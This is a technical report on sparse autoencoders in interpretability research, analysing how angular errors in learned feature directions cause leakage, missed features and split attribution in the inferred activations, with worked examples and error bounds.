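# How errors in learned feature directions distort the activations read from sparse autoencoders

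## Features, learned directions and inferred activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. Each activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. The SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, look at which directions enter the sum and how strongly. They treat the result as an inventory of what the larger network was representing on that input, such as French text, a date or a line of code. This inventory can be wrong for many reasons, and this report covers a geometric one. A learned direction may point somewhat away from the direction the network uses, which makes the strengths computed with it inaccurate, often for neighbouring features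 too.

### The linear sparse model and superposition

Let x be an activation vector, the m numbers that a network produces at some layer for one input. The model behind SAEs supposes that

x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ.

Each fⱼ is the true direction of one feature, a unit vector, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. A feature is a variable that the network encodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". On any one input, nearly all the zⱼ are zero. The features with non-zero values form the support, and their number is the L0 of that input. The claim that networks store features in this additive way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

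In the formula, n, the number of features, can exceed m, the number of dimensions. The best-known demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a reading along one picks up 0.31 of whatever is present along the next.

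Features that are rarely present can share a direction with few errors. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one line and each is present with probability p. A readout that assigns positive values to one feature and negative values to the other errs only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is one input in 400.

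A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so some directions in a dictionary of n must overlap once n exceeds m. The dictionary's coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions in it. Coherence is always at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), a classical result called the Welch bound that Shi and colleagues restate. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.035, an angle of 88°. Even small overlaps can add up. With k features present, each at a value of at most 1, the cross-talk along any one direction can reach k times the coherence. At the minimum coherence, that is 1.8 for k = 50, which is more than the signal itself. Overlaps of mixed sign usually cancel to a large extent, so this figure describes the worst input rather than a typical one.

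When n exceeds m, infinitely many codes (lists of values zⱼ) produce the same x, so the original code cannot be recovered without assuming sparsity. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the standard condition under which a code with at most k non-zero entries is the only such code that produces x. Two such codes differ in at most 2k places, so it is enough that no combination of 2k or fewer directions, with non-zero weights, sums to zero. Three directions at 120° in a plane fail this condition because they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally present is identical to an input with none.

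The method used to read the features matters as much as their geometry. For a million features with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a method that exploits sparsity needs about 920 dimensions, while a single linear map needs about 20,000. Both figures come from formulas with unknown constants, and the arithmetic works only if those constants are set to one, so the figures are useful for little beyond comparing the two methods.

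### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a code ẑ, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂. In the basic version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it up to notation,

ẑ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dẑ + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each coordinate ẑᵢ belongs to one latent. A latent owns a row of W, its encoder weights, and a column of D, its learned direction dᵢ. The columns together are the learned dictionary, and ẑᵢ is the latent's inferred activation. There are usually far more latents than dimensions: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, concentrated on 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million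 latents on GPT-4.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues hold the columns of D at length one, as does most later work. Without this constraint, the optimiser could lower the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every code, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and the codes no sparser.

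The L1 penalty is known to also shrink the entries that should be large. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes values above it unchanged.

The loss has no term for agreement with the true directions, and reconstruction is a poor substitute for one. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would be of no interest.

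### Three rules for getting a code from a dictionary

Even when the dictionary is fixed, different rules for computing the code give different results.

The rule that requires the least computation takes the inner product of x with each direction and keeps the values above a threshold t. It computes each latent independently of the others.

Given a support, which is a short list of latents that are allowed to be non-zero, least squares finds the values for those latents that bring Dẑ closest to x. A separate step has to choose the support, and if it chooses the wrong latents, the values will also be wrong.

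The Lasso chooses which latents are active and their values together, by minimising ½‖x − Dẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁ separately for each input. Solvers such as ISTA and the faster FISTA start with every entry of the code at zero. They take a step that lowers the reconstruction error, shrink every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, and repeat until the code stops changing. Once one latent accounts for part of x, latents with similar directions have less left to reconstruct.

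An example with two directions in a plane shows the difference. The first row of the table below uses orthogonal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other rows use (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The threshold t and the penalty λ are both 0.1, and least squares is allowed to use both latents.

| Directions | True values | x | Inner products | Least squares | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
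| Orthogonal | 1, 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Cosine 0.6 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Cosine 0.6 | 1, 0.5 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.3, 1.1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.94, 0.44 |

For orthogonal directions, the rules agree except that the Lasso always shrinks the activations. For coherent directions, the inner products are inaccurate. In the second row, the second latent fires at 0.6 although its feature is absent. This is leakage, meaning activation that belongs to one feature but appears on another's latent. In the third row, leakage inflates both values and nearly hides that one feature is twice as strong as the other. Keeping only the largest inner product, as a TopK rule with k = 1 would, corrects the second row but misses the second feature in the third, where it returns 1.3 and 0. Least squares would also return 1.3 there if the list contained only the first latent.

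This example uses only true directions, so the errors come entirely from the inference rule. A wrong activation by itself therefore does not prove that a direction is wrong.

### Encoder weights and decoder directions are separate parameters

An SAE's encoder resembles the inner-product rule, but it can take inner products with directions other than the decoder's. In the coherent example, let the encoder rows be (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each is at right angles to the other latent's decoder direction, so leakage vanishes and a single matrix multiplication returns the true values in both rows. Removing the leakage requires each encoder row to be 36.9° away from its own latent's decoder direction.

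In trained SAEs, a latent's encoder weights can point in a different direction from its decoder. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different sorts of base64 strings (a way of writing binary data as text). Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder weights pointed further apart, which helps keep the three from being confused. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a replication in which the median cosine between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction was only 0.5, an angle of 60°. The two are often equal at the start of training. Gao and colleagues and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then update the two separately.

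With more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder rows can cancel all the cross-talk, because a product of matrices that passes through m dimensions cannot equal the identity on n > m features. The threshold has to suppress the rest, either for each latent separately or by ranking the latents. For this reason *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as *amortised* sparse inference: training produces an encoder that computes codes in one pass, and those codes may differ from the solution that per-input inference, such as the Lasso, would find. Bricken and colleagues accepted this partly for speed and partly because they worried that an iterative solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles the network's own layers. Their worry is reasonable, but it does not make the one-pass codes more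 accurate.

### Angular error, and how to measure the damage

The angular error θ is the angle between a learned direction d and the true direction f it is matched to. Both have length one, so their inner product is cos θ, and d splits into a part of length cos θ along f and a part of length sin θ perpendicular to f. Papers nearly always report the cosine, which makes the error look smaller than the angle does.

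| Cosine similarity | Angular error θ | Part at right angles, sin θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 0.71 |

The table includes a row for 0.80 because one of the synthetic tests in the survey by Shi and colleagues counts a feature as recovered once its cosine with some learned direction exceeds that value. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) quotes recovery rates at a stricter threshold of 0.9, where a "recovered" direction can still be off by more than 25°.

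This kind of tilt can distort the inferred activations in three ways. A latent may fire when its feature is absent (spurious firing) or stay at zero when its feature is present but weak (missed weak features). A single feature's activation may also be divided among several neighbouring latents (split attribution).

Precision and recall detect the first two errors. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the matched feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. If a latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature occurs on 160 inputs in total, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5. Both measures ignore how strongly the latent fires.

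The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) takes the magnitudes into account. It pairs latents with features one to one, correlates each latent's inferred activation with its feature's true value over many inputs, and averages the correlations. Correlation ignores scale, so a latent that always returns 70% of the true value still has a correlation of 1. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity, computed from the directions instead of the activations.

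### The assumption that true directions exist

Angular error makes sense only if a feature has a true direction. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they saw the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. Some quantities do not fit the one-direction format. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. It is still disputed whether that circle is a single feature, in which case θ is undefined, or a set of correlated features.

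The activations alone cannot determine which dictionary is correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that multiplying the dictionary by any invertible matrix, and the codes by its inverse, reproduces every activation exactly. Choosing one dictionary over another requires further assumptions, above all sparsity.

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the true directions, draws sparse values for the features, adds up the activations and trains an SAE on the result, so every θ, precision and recall can be computed directly. For a trained language model, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, no generating dictionary is available for comparison, so researchers have to test an interpretation of each latent instead. Precision and recall then measure how well that interpretation predicts when the latent fires. For example, Gao and colleagues report a GPT-2 small latent whose firing is predicted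 by a short pattern of words with precision 0.97 and recall 0.56. A high score is compatible with any angular error, because a badly tilted latent may still fire predictably.

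## Two features and one tilted direction

Suppose a network encodes only two features, so every activation vector is x = a·f₁ + b·f₂, with a and b never negative. The angle between the true directions f₁ and f₂ is φ. In the SAE, latent 2 has learned the correct direction, d₂ = f₂, but latent 1 has learned a direction d₁ that is tilted away from f₁ by an angle θ in the same plane. Trigonometry gives the inferred activations for any a, b, φ and θ, and even this simple case produces false firings and missed features. Split attribution needs a slightly different arrangement, with one feature between two learned directions.

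### Solving for both latents

Let d₁ tilt away from f₂, so that the learned directions are φ + θ apart. An exact solve finds the z₁ and z₂ for which z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = x. Two non-parallel directions in a plane allow exactly one such pair. The exact solve is the least-squares rule with both latents in the support, and its reconstruction error is zero.

Compare the two sides of the equation along the line at right angles to f₂. Feature 2 and latent 2 have no component there. One unit of f₁ has a component of sin φ and one unit of d₁ has a component of sin(φ + θ), so latent 1 must take the value

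z₁ = a · sin φ / sin(φ + θ).

Then compare the two sides along the line at right angles to f₁. Here f₁ drops out, one unit of f₂ contributes sin φ, and one unit of d₁ contributes −sin θ, because d₁ points to the far side of f₁. The equation becomes z₂·sin φ − z₁·sin θ = b·sin φ, and putting in the value of z₁ gives

z₂ = b + a · sin θ / sin(φ + θ).

The extra term is leakage from feature 1. It does not depend on b, so latent 2 fires even when feature 2 is absent.

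For a tilt towards f₂, with θ smaller than φ, the same steps apply with −θ in place of θ:

z₁ = a · sin φ / sin(φ − θ) and z₂ = b − a · sin θ / sin(φ − θ).

The leakage now has a minus sign, so the activation read from latent 2 is too low. When θ = φ, the two learned directions coincide, so the equation no longer has a unique solution.

The next table gives the values for an angular error of 10°, which is a cosine similarity of 0.985.

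| Angle φ between the features | Tilt of d₁ | Latent 1 | Leakage on latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | away from f₂ | 1.02a | +0.18a |
| 90° | towards f₂ | 1.02a | −0.18a |
| 60° | away from f₂ | 0.92a | +0.18a |
| 60° | towards f₂ | 1.13a | −0.23a |
| 30° | away from f₂ | 0.78a | +0.27a |
| 30° | towards f₂ | 1.46a | −0.51a |

For very small tilts, the size of the leakage is close to a·θ/sin φ, with θ in radians, whichever way d₁ tilts. The same tilt therefore causes more leakage when the features are coherent, and twice as much at φ = 30° as when they are orthogonal. For features 30° apart, tilting d₁ by 10° towards f₂ causes more leakage than tilting it 10° away, because the learned directions end up 20° apart instead of 40°.

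The closeness of the learned directions matters because the autoencoder reconstructs x by combining them. If d₁ and d₂ nearly coincide, a small step from one toward the other requires a large increase in one latent's value and a large decrease in the other's. Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, calculated the size of this effect for Lasso codes. When the input moves a short distance along d₁ − d₂ and both latents are active, the code moves 1/√(1 − d₁·d₂) times as far. That factor is 1.1 for learned directions 80° apart, 2.1 at 40° and 4.1 at 20°, and it grows without limit as the directions merge. A tilt has a similar effect, since replacing a·f₁ with a·d₁ leaves a remainder that the two latents must make up by changing their values. Close pairs do occur in learned dictionaries. In one trained on handwritten digits, Seung found pairs with a cosine above 0.5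 among the directions active on a single image.

### False firings, missed features and the sign of the tilt

Suppose the two features are orthogonal, the learned direction for latent 2 is tilted 10° away from f₂, and the input contains only feature 1, at a = 10. Latent 2 then reads 1.76. It would give the same reading for an input containing only feature 2 at 1.76, so latent 2 alone doesn't show which feature is present.

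Now let d₁ tilt towards f₂, and let feature 2 be weakly present, with a = 10 and b = 1.5. The exact solve gives latent 2 the value 1.5 − 1.76 = −0.26. SAE codes cannot be negative, so the best allowed value is zero, and feature 2 disappears from the code. Latent 1 is then 10.11. The reconstruction error has length 0.26, and its squared length is 0.07% of that of x. An SAE can thus reconstruct this input almost perfectly while its code omits one of the two features.

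A non-negative code loses feature 2 whenever b/a is below sin θ / sin(φ − θ). With θ at 10°, that cut-off is 0.18 for orthogonal features and 0.51 for features 30° apart, so in the second case a feature half as strong as its neighbour is lost. When the cosine similarity between the learned and true directions is 0.90, the stricter of the two recovery thresholds mentioned earlier, the leakage between orthogonal features is 0.48a.

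How often the damage occurs depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A tilt away from f₂ makes latent 2 fire whenever either feature is present, so its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.51. A tilt towards f₂ can make latent 2 miss its feature, but only on inputs that also contain feature 1, so its recall is at least 0.95 and its precision is 1. By these measures, tilting away does far more harm when the features are independent.

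This loss of precision barely lowers the correlation between latent 2 and feature 2. If the features are orthogonal and a and b are independent with equal variance, the correlation under a tilt away is exactly cos θ, which is 0.985 at 10°. Because the false firings are small compared with the true ones, a latent can add a near-perfect score to the mean correlation coefficient even when half its firings are false.

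The comparison reverses for features that usually appear together. If feature 2 nearly always accompanies a much stronger feature 1, a tilt towards f₂ can erase feature 2 on most of its occurrences. Training seems to produce a tilt with the harmful sign in both cases. In the toy SAEs of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), positive correlation tilted learned directions towards the other feature, negative correlation tilted them away, and uncorrelated features produced no tilt.

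The Lasso penalty lowers the false reading but does not separate it from a true one. Seung's formula for the active part of a Lasso code implies that two active latents each read λ/(1 + d₁·d₂) lower than in the exact solve. With a = 10, b = 0, λ = 1 and a tilt of 10° away from an orthogonal f₂, the false reading on latent 2 falls from 1.76 to 0.55. If feature 2 is present alone at 1.5, the same Lasso gives a reading of 0.50, so a threshold high enough to remove the false reading also removes the true one.

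### Inner products put the error on the other latent

For orthogonal features, the inner-product rule gives latent 2 the correct value, b, because d₂ = f₂ and f₁ has no component along d₂. Only latent 1 has an error. If d₁ tilts towards f₂ by an angle θ, latent 1 has the value a·cos θ + b·sin θ, so it fires at b·sin θ when only feature 2 is present.

| Tilt of d₁ (orthogonal features) | Exact solve | Inner products |
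|---|---|---|
| Away from f₂ | latent 1: a/cos θ; latent 2: b + a·tan θ | latent 1: a·cos θ − b·sin θ; latent 2: b |
| Towards f₂ | latent 1: a/cos θ; latent 2: b − a·tan θ | latent 1: a·cos θ + b·sin θ; latent 2: b |

The same tilt therefore causes opposite kinds of error in the two methods. If latent 1's direction leans towards f₂, the exact solve misses a weak feature 2, while inner products make latent 1 fire for feature 2. If it leans away, the exact solve reports a feature 2 that is absent, and inner products can miss a weak feature 1 when feature 2 is strong. A proof in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the many-latent version of the inner-product case. With an inner-product encoder and no threshold above zero, a feature active alone fires every latent whose direction has a positive inner product with it, however small. The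 size of the inner product affects only how strongly the latent fires.

For coherent features, inner products leak even without a tilt, and a tilt changes the amount only modestly. If f₁ and f₂ are 30° apart and only feature 2 is active, latent 1 reads 0.87b with a perfect d₁, 0.94b when d₁ is tilted 10° towards f₂, and 0.77b when it is tilted 10° away.

The exact solve puts the false reading on latent 2, even though that latent's direction is perfect, because each encoder row that would carry out the solve must be at right angles to the other latent's decoder direction. With orthogonal features, the row for latent 2 must be at right angles to the tilted d₁, so it turns away from f₂ by the same angle θ and picks up a·tan θ from feature 1. The row for latent 1 must be at right angles to f₂, so it points exactly along f₁. Latent 1 therefore fires exactly when its feature is present, and in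 proportion to it, even though its learned direction is wrong. Comparing each latent's cosine similarity with its own precision would show the low precision on the latent with a cosine of 1.

Other measurements support Nanda's finding that a latent's trained encoder and decoder weights point in different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between the two in publicly released SAEs. The average was about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and lower again for Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean of 0.57. The cosine was lower for latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary, as expected if encoder rows turn to avoid cross-talk.

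In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) tested for this more directly. They trained four kinds of SAE on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and about 40 active at once. When the encoder was free to differ from the decoder, latents that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but the inner product between one latent's encoder row and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. For such pairs, a trained encoder behaves more like the exact solve than like the inner-product rule. The match is only approximate because each support requires different encoder rows, and an SAE has only one row per latent. The distance from the least-squares solution shrank during training but never reached zero.

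The encoder cancels cross-talk between the learned directions. This does not correct a tilt, because the leakage in the two-feature example comes from the difference between a learned direction and a true one.

Tying the encoder to the decoder can create a tilt. Costa and Tolooshams show that when the two share unit-length weights and have no bias, inner products can agree with least squares on a varied set of codes only if the directions active together are orthogonal. In their tied SAEs, the pairs most strongly active together had cosines near zero or slightly negative. Suppose the true features are 60° apart and d₁ tilts 30° outwards, which makes the learned pair orthogonal. Least squares and the inner products then agree exactly, and both give latent 1 the value 0.87a and latent 2 the value b + 0.5a. Costa and Tolooshams do not assume true directions, so this example applies their result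 and is not one of their findings.

An encoder bias corrects for cross-talk only on average. In the tied SAEs that had one, the learned biases closely matched the value that would cancel each latent's mean cross-talk over the inputs on which it fires. Because the bias is fixed, it overcorrects when the neighbouring latent is inactive and undercorrects when that latent is unusually active.

### One feature shared by two latents

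Suppose now that a feature with true direction v has no learned direction of its own, but lies midway between two that are each off by θ. With u a unit vector at right angles to v, these are

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

Adding d₊ and d₋ cancels the u parts and leaves 2cos θ · v, so an input x = a·v equals a/(2cos θ) times d₊ plus a/(2cos θ) times d₋. The exact solve gives each latent the value a/(2cos θ), which is 0.51a at θ = 10°, and the reconstruction error is zero. At the same angle, the inner-product rule would give each latent 0.98a. This would count the feature twice, and the two contributions together would reconstruct 1.94a.

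*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this construction to prove that activations lying along one line do not determine a unique dictionary. If the space has at least three dimensions and the SAE has at least four latents and allows at least two to be active at a time, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct these activations perfectly. The proof varies θ and u, using two latents for positive a and two more, pointing the opposite way, for negative a. Two of these SAEs can have nearly orthogonal active directions. If θ is about 72° in both and their u vectors are orthogonal, every cosine between an active direction in one and an active direction in the other is about 0.1 in absolute value.

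Removing one of the two latents leaves a/(2cos θ) times the other's direction. This is half of the feature plus a component of (a·tan θ)/2 along u, which the removed latent used to cancel. The squared error is a²/(4cos²θ), of which a²·tan²θ/4 is at right angles to the feature. Removing both latents gives a squared error of a², all of it along the feature.

| θ | Each latent | Sum of the two | Squared error, one removed | Part at right angles to v |
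|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.51a | 1.02a | 0.26a² | 0.01a² |
| 45° | 0.71a | 1.41a | 0.50a² | 0.25a² |
| 60° | 1.00a | 2.00a | 1.00a² | 0.75a² |
| 75° | 1.93a | 3.86a | 3.73a² | 3.48a² |

Beyond 60°, removing one latent does more harm than removing both. This affects a common test of a latent's importance, in which researchers set the latent to zero and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. A large effect may mean that the latent carries something important, or that it was cancelling part of another latent.

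The even split is also easily upset by a small component c along u, whether from noise or another feature. The two readings become a/(2cos θ) ± c/(2sin θ). For θ = 10° and a = 10, a component of c = 1 changes the readings from 5.1 and 5.1 to 8.0 and 2.2. At c = 1.76, one latent has the whole activation and the other reads zero. Only the sum of the readings stays fixed, at a/cos θ, and someone who inspects latents one at a time will not see that sum.

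An L1 penalty discourages splitting, since one latent aligned with v could reconstruct a·v with a value of a. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that no set of non-negative values on unit-length directions can reconstruct a·v with a sum smaller than a. The amount by which splitting increases the sum depends heavily on the angle. Two latents at 75° to v need values that sum to nearly four times a, while two at 10° need only 1.5% more than a, so the penalty creates little pressure to merge them. TopK does not penalise the size of the values, so it creates no such pressure at any angle.

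Some evidence suggests that trained SAEs do this at large angles. The signal here is the first principal component, the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. It carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models studied. The researchers took the 50 latents with the largest removal effects in a GPT-2 SAE and removed only the part of each one's contribution at right angles to that component. This reproduced 97.5% of the damage from removing the latents whole. The same test gave 92% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also measured how much the right-angle parts cancel, by dividing the sum of their squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. For the latents most aligned with the component, this ratio ran from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Random sets of latents gave about 1.

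The effect of a penalty fits the theory less well. Adding one to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But partly aligned latents increased from about 65 to about 1,300 per run instead of being replaced by a single aligned one, and they became much more consistent between runs. The two-latent construction also treats all solutions as equally good, which does not seem to hold for real activations. When researchers retrained only the aligned latents from 40 random starts across eight models, no attempt came within 1% of the original error. Nobody has shown that the principal component, a statistical direction, is also the direction of a feature.

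### A tilt aimed at a feature and a tilt in a random direction

The tilts so far lay in the plane of the two features, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions, a learned direction can also tilt in many other ways. We can write it as d₁ = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · u, where u is the direction of the error, at right angles to f₁. At θ = 20°, a latent with activation a contributes 0.34a along u. If u is the direction of another feature, the full 0.34a is added along that feature's direction. The exact solve from the start of the section would then raise or lower the activation of that feature's latent by 0.36a.

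If u is random, it overlaps very little with a given latent. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of the order of 1/√d (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026), which is 0.036 for d = 768. A dictionary has thousands of directions, so the worst case depends on the largest overlap among them. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of these extreme angles as the number of directions grows, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an exact formula for the expected largest overlap. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between one direction and any other averages about 0.15.

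The most affected of the other latents receives about 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.05a because of the tilt, and a typical one about 0.01a. An SAE's threshold would usually remove amounts this small. Contributions from random tilts on many latents add up, but their signs are mixed, so they partly cancel. Forty other latents, all active at a and all off by 20° in random directions, would typically contribute about 0.08a to the reading of a given latent, which is less than a quarter of what a single tilt aimed at that latent would contribute.

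The gap between random and aimed tilts grows with model size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the average largest overlap is below 0.1 in 6,000 or more dimensions, even with ten trillion directions. The worst leak from a random tilt of 20° is then about 0.03a, while an aimed tilt of the same size still contributes 0.34a.

The error from a random tilt mostly appears in the reconstruction. On an input a·f₁, the best activation for latent 1 alone is a·cos θ, which leaves 12% of the squared length unexplained at 20°. If u is random, forty other active latents in 768 dimensions can make up only about 5% of that remainder. A tilt away from an orthogonal f₂ leaves no remainder, because latent 2 supplies the missing part exactly. A tilt towards f₂ leaves a remainder only when feature 2 is absent or too weak for latent 2 to compensate. Training on reconstruction therefore works against random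 tilts much more reliably than against tilts towards or away from another feature, which do far more damage to the activations. At 20°, the cosine similarity between d₁ and f₁ is 0.94 for both kinds of tilt.

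## What proofs guarantee when every direction is slightly wrong

An SAE may have dozens of latents active on one input, each with a direction that is wrong by a different amount and in a different way, and the code contains the combined effect of these errors. Researchers in dictionary learning, the older field to which SAEs belong, encountered this problem early because their algorithms have to compute codes while the dictionary is still being learned. They have proved that codes can tolerate small errors in the directions. But where the proofs give numbers, the permitted error is usually a fraction of a degree, and the dictionary must be far less coherent than an SAE's can be.

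### The error for k active features

Let F be the matrix of true directions, with columns f₁, …, fₙ, and let D be the learned dictionary, numbered so that latent i matches feature i. Take an input whose support S contains k features. Then x = F_S z_S, where F_S keeps only the columns in S and z_S holds their values. Suppose that some earlier step has already found S. Least squares gives

ẑ_S = D_S⁺x,

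where D_S⁺, the pseudoinverse of D_S, is the matrix that returns the least-squares values for any x. If the columns of D_S are linearly independent, D_S⁺D_S is the identity. Writing F_S as D_S − (D_S − F_S) therefore gives

ẑ_S − z_S = −D_S⁺(D_S − F_S)z_S.

This formula is exact. The product (D_S − F_S)z_S is the sum of the column errors dᵢ − fᵢ, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Up to sign, this sum is the remainder left after reconstructing the activation from the learned directions with the true feature values. Multiplying by D_S⁺ converts as much of this remainder as possible into changes in the code.

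Each step has a limit. Let ε be the length of the largest column error, which for an angular error θ is 2 sin(θ/2), or about 0.17 at 10°. The remainder can be no longer than ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code. D_S⁺ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of D_S, meaning the shortest length that D_S gives to any code of length one. The coherence μ of the learned dictionary limits how small σ can be. For a code v with k entries, the squared length of D_S v is ‖v‖₂² plus cross-terms, and those cross-terms add up to at most (k − 1)μ‖v‖₂² in size. So σ² is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, and

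‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ ε‖z‖₁ / √(1 − (k − 1)μ).

The bound can be close to the actual error. In the worst row of the earlier two-feature table (features 30° apart and a 10° tilt towards the neighbour), when only feature 1 is present, the bound is 0.71a and the error has length 0.69a.

The bound depends on the angle through ε, which is nearly proportional to the angle for small tilts. More active features raise the bound both by increasing ‖z‖₁ and by shrinking the denominator. Coherence affects only the denominator, so it can only amplify existing errors. With perfect directions and the correct support, least squares recovers the activations exactly however coherent the dictionary is, provided that the active directions are linearly independent.

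### When the tilts add up and when they cancel

The numerator of the bound assumes that all the column errors point the same way, which gives the remainder a length of kεa for k equal features. If the errors are at right angles to each other or point in random directions, the length is only about √k·εa.

To see how errors in the learned directions affect the code, suppose forty features with orthogonal true directions are all active at the value a, and each learned direction is off by 10°. A forty-first feature, orthogonal to the others, is absent. Its latent has a perfect learned direction g, and the least-squares fit includes that latent.

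| How the forty directions tilt (768 dimensions) | The forty latents | Latent of the absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| All away from g | 1.02a | +7.1a |
| All towards g | 1.02a | −7.1a |
| All towards g, negative values not allowed | 0.45a | 0 |
| Some towards g and some away, at random | 1.02a | typically ±1.1a |
| In random directions | 0.98a, give or take 0.04a | typically ±0.04a |

In the first row, each tilt contributes 0.18a to the last latent, so forty of them make an absent feature look seven times as strong as any feature that is present. The total error here grows in proportion to k. In the fourth row, the contributions have different signs, so the total grows in proportion to √k. The error in the last row also grows in proportion to √k, but it is much smaller because random directions barely overlap with g.

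The third row is closest to an SAE, whose codes cannot be negative. The last latent correctly stays at zero, but then nothing cancels the component along g that the other forty share. Least squares reduces that component by cutting all forty codes to less than half their true values. Each latent is tilted by only 10°, which on its own would change the reading by 1.5%.

Whether an SAE's errors grow like k or like √k therefore depends on what causes the tilts. If positive correlation pulls directions together, as in the toy SAEs described earlier, one feature that co-occurs with many others could pull many directions towards itself, and the errors would then grow like k.

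### How much coherence the bound can tolerate

The bound applies only if (k − 1)μ is less than 1. The exact formula covers the first three rows of the table, where every tilted direction has a cosine of about 0.17 with g, but the bound does not. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, even the minimum coherence of 0.035 allows at most 29 active latents. Random directions have a coherence of at least 0.15, which allows at most seven.

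Most sets of active latents do not include the dictionary's most closely aligned pair of directions, so the smallest singular value of the matrix of active directions is more informative than the coherence. For 40 random directions in 768 dimensions, this value is near 1 − √(40/768), or 0.77, by standard random-matrix theory, so errors are amplified by a factor of only about 1.3. Amplification can therefore be small for typical sets of active latents even in a dictionary for which the coherence bound gives no guarantee.

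So far, the support has been correct, which an SAE's encoder does not ensure. A similar argument covers any code ẑ with at most k non-zero entries, however it was obtained. Let r be the length of its reconstruction error. The difference ẑ − z has at most 2k non-zero entries, and

D(ẑ − z) = (Dẑ − x) + (F − D)z.

The right-hand side has length at most r + ε‖z‖₁. Dividing by σ₂ₖ, the smallest singular value of any 2k columns of D, gives

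‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ (r + ε‖z‖₁)/σ₂ₖ.

The code must include every feature whose true value exceeds this bound, and any latent that reads above the bound reflects a feature that is actually present. If reconstruction is perfect, only the column errors contribute to the bound, so halving them halves it. Good reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate code if σ₂ₖ is close to zero, because very different codes can then produce almost the same x.

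### Finding the support from inner products

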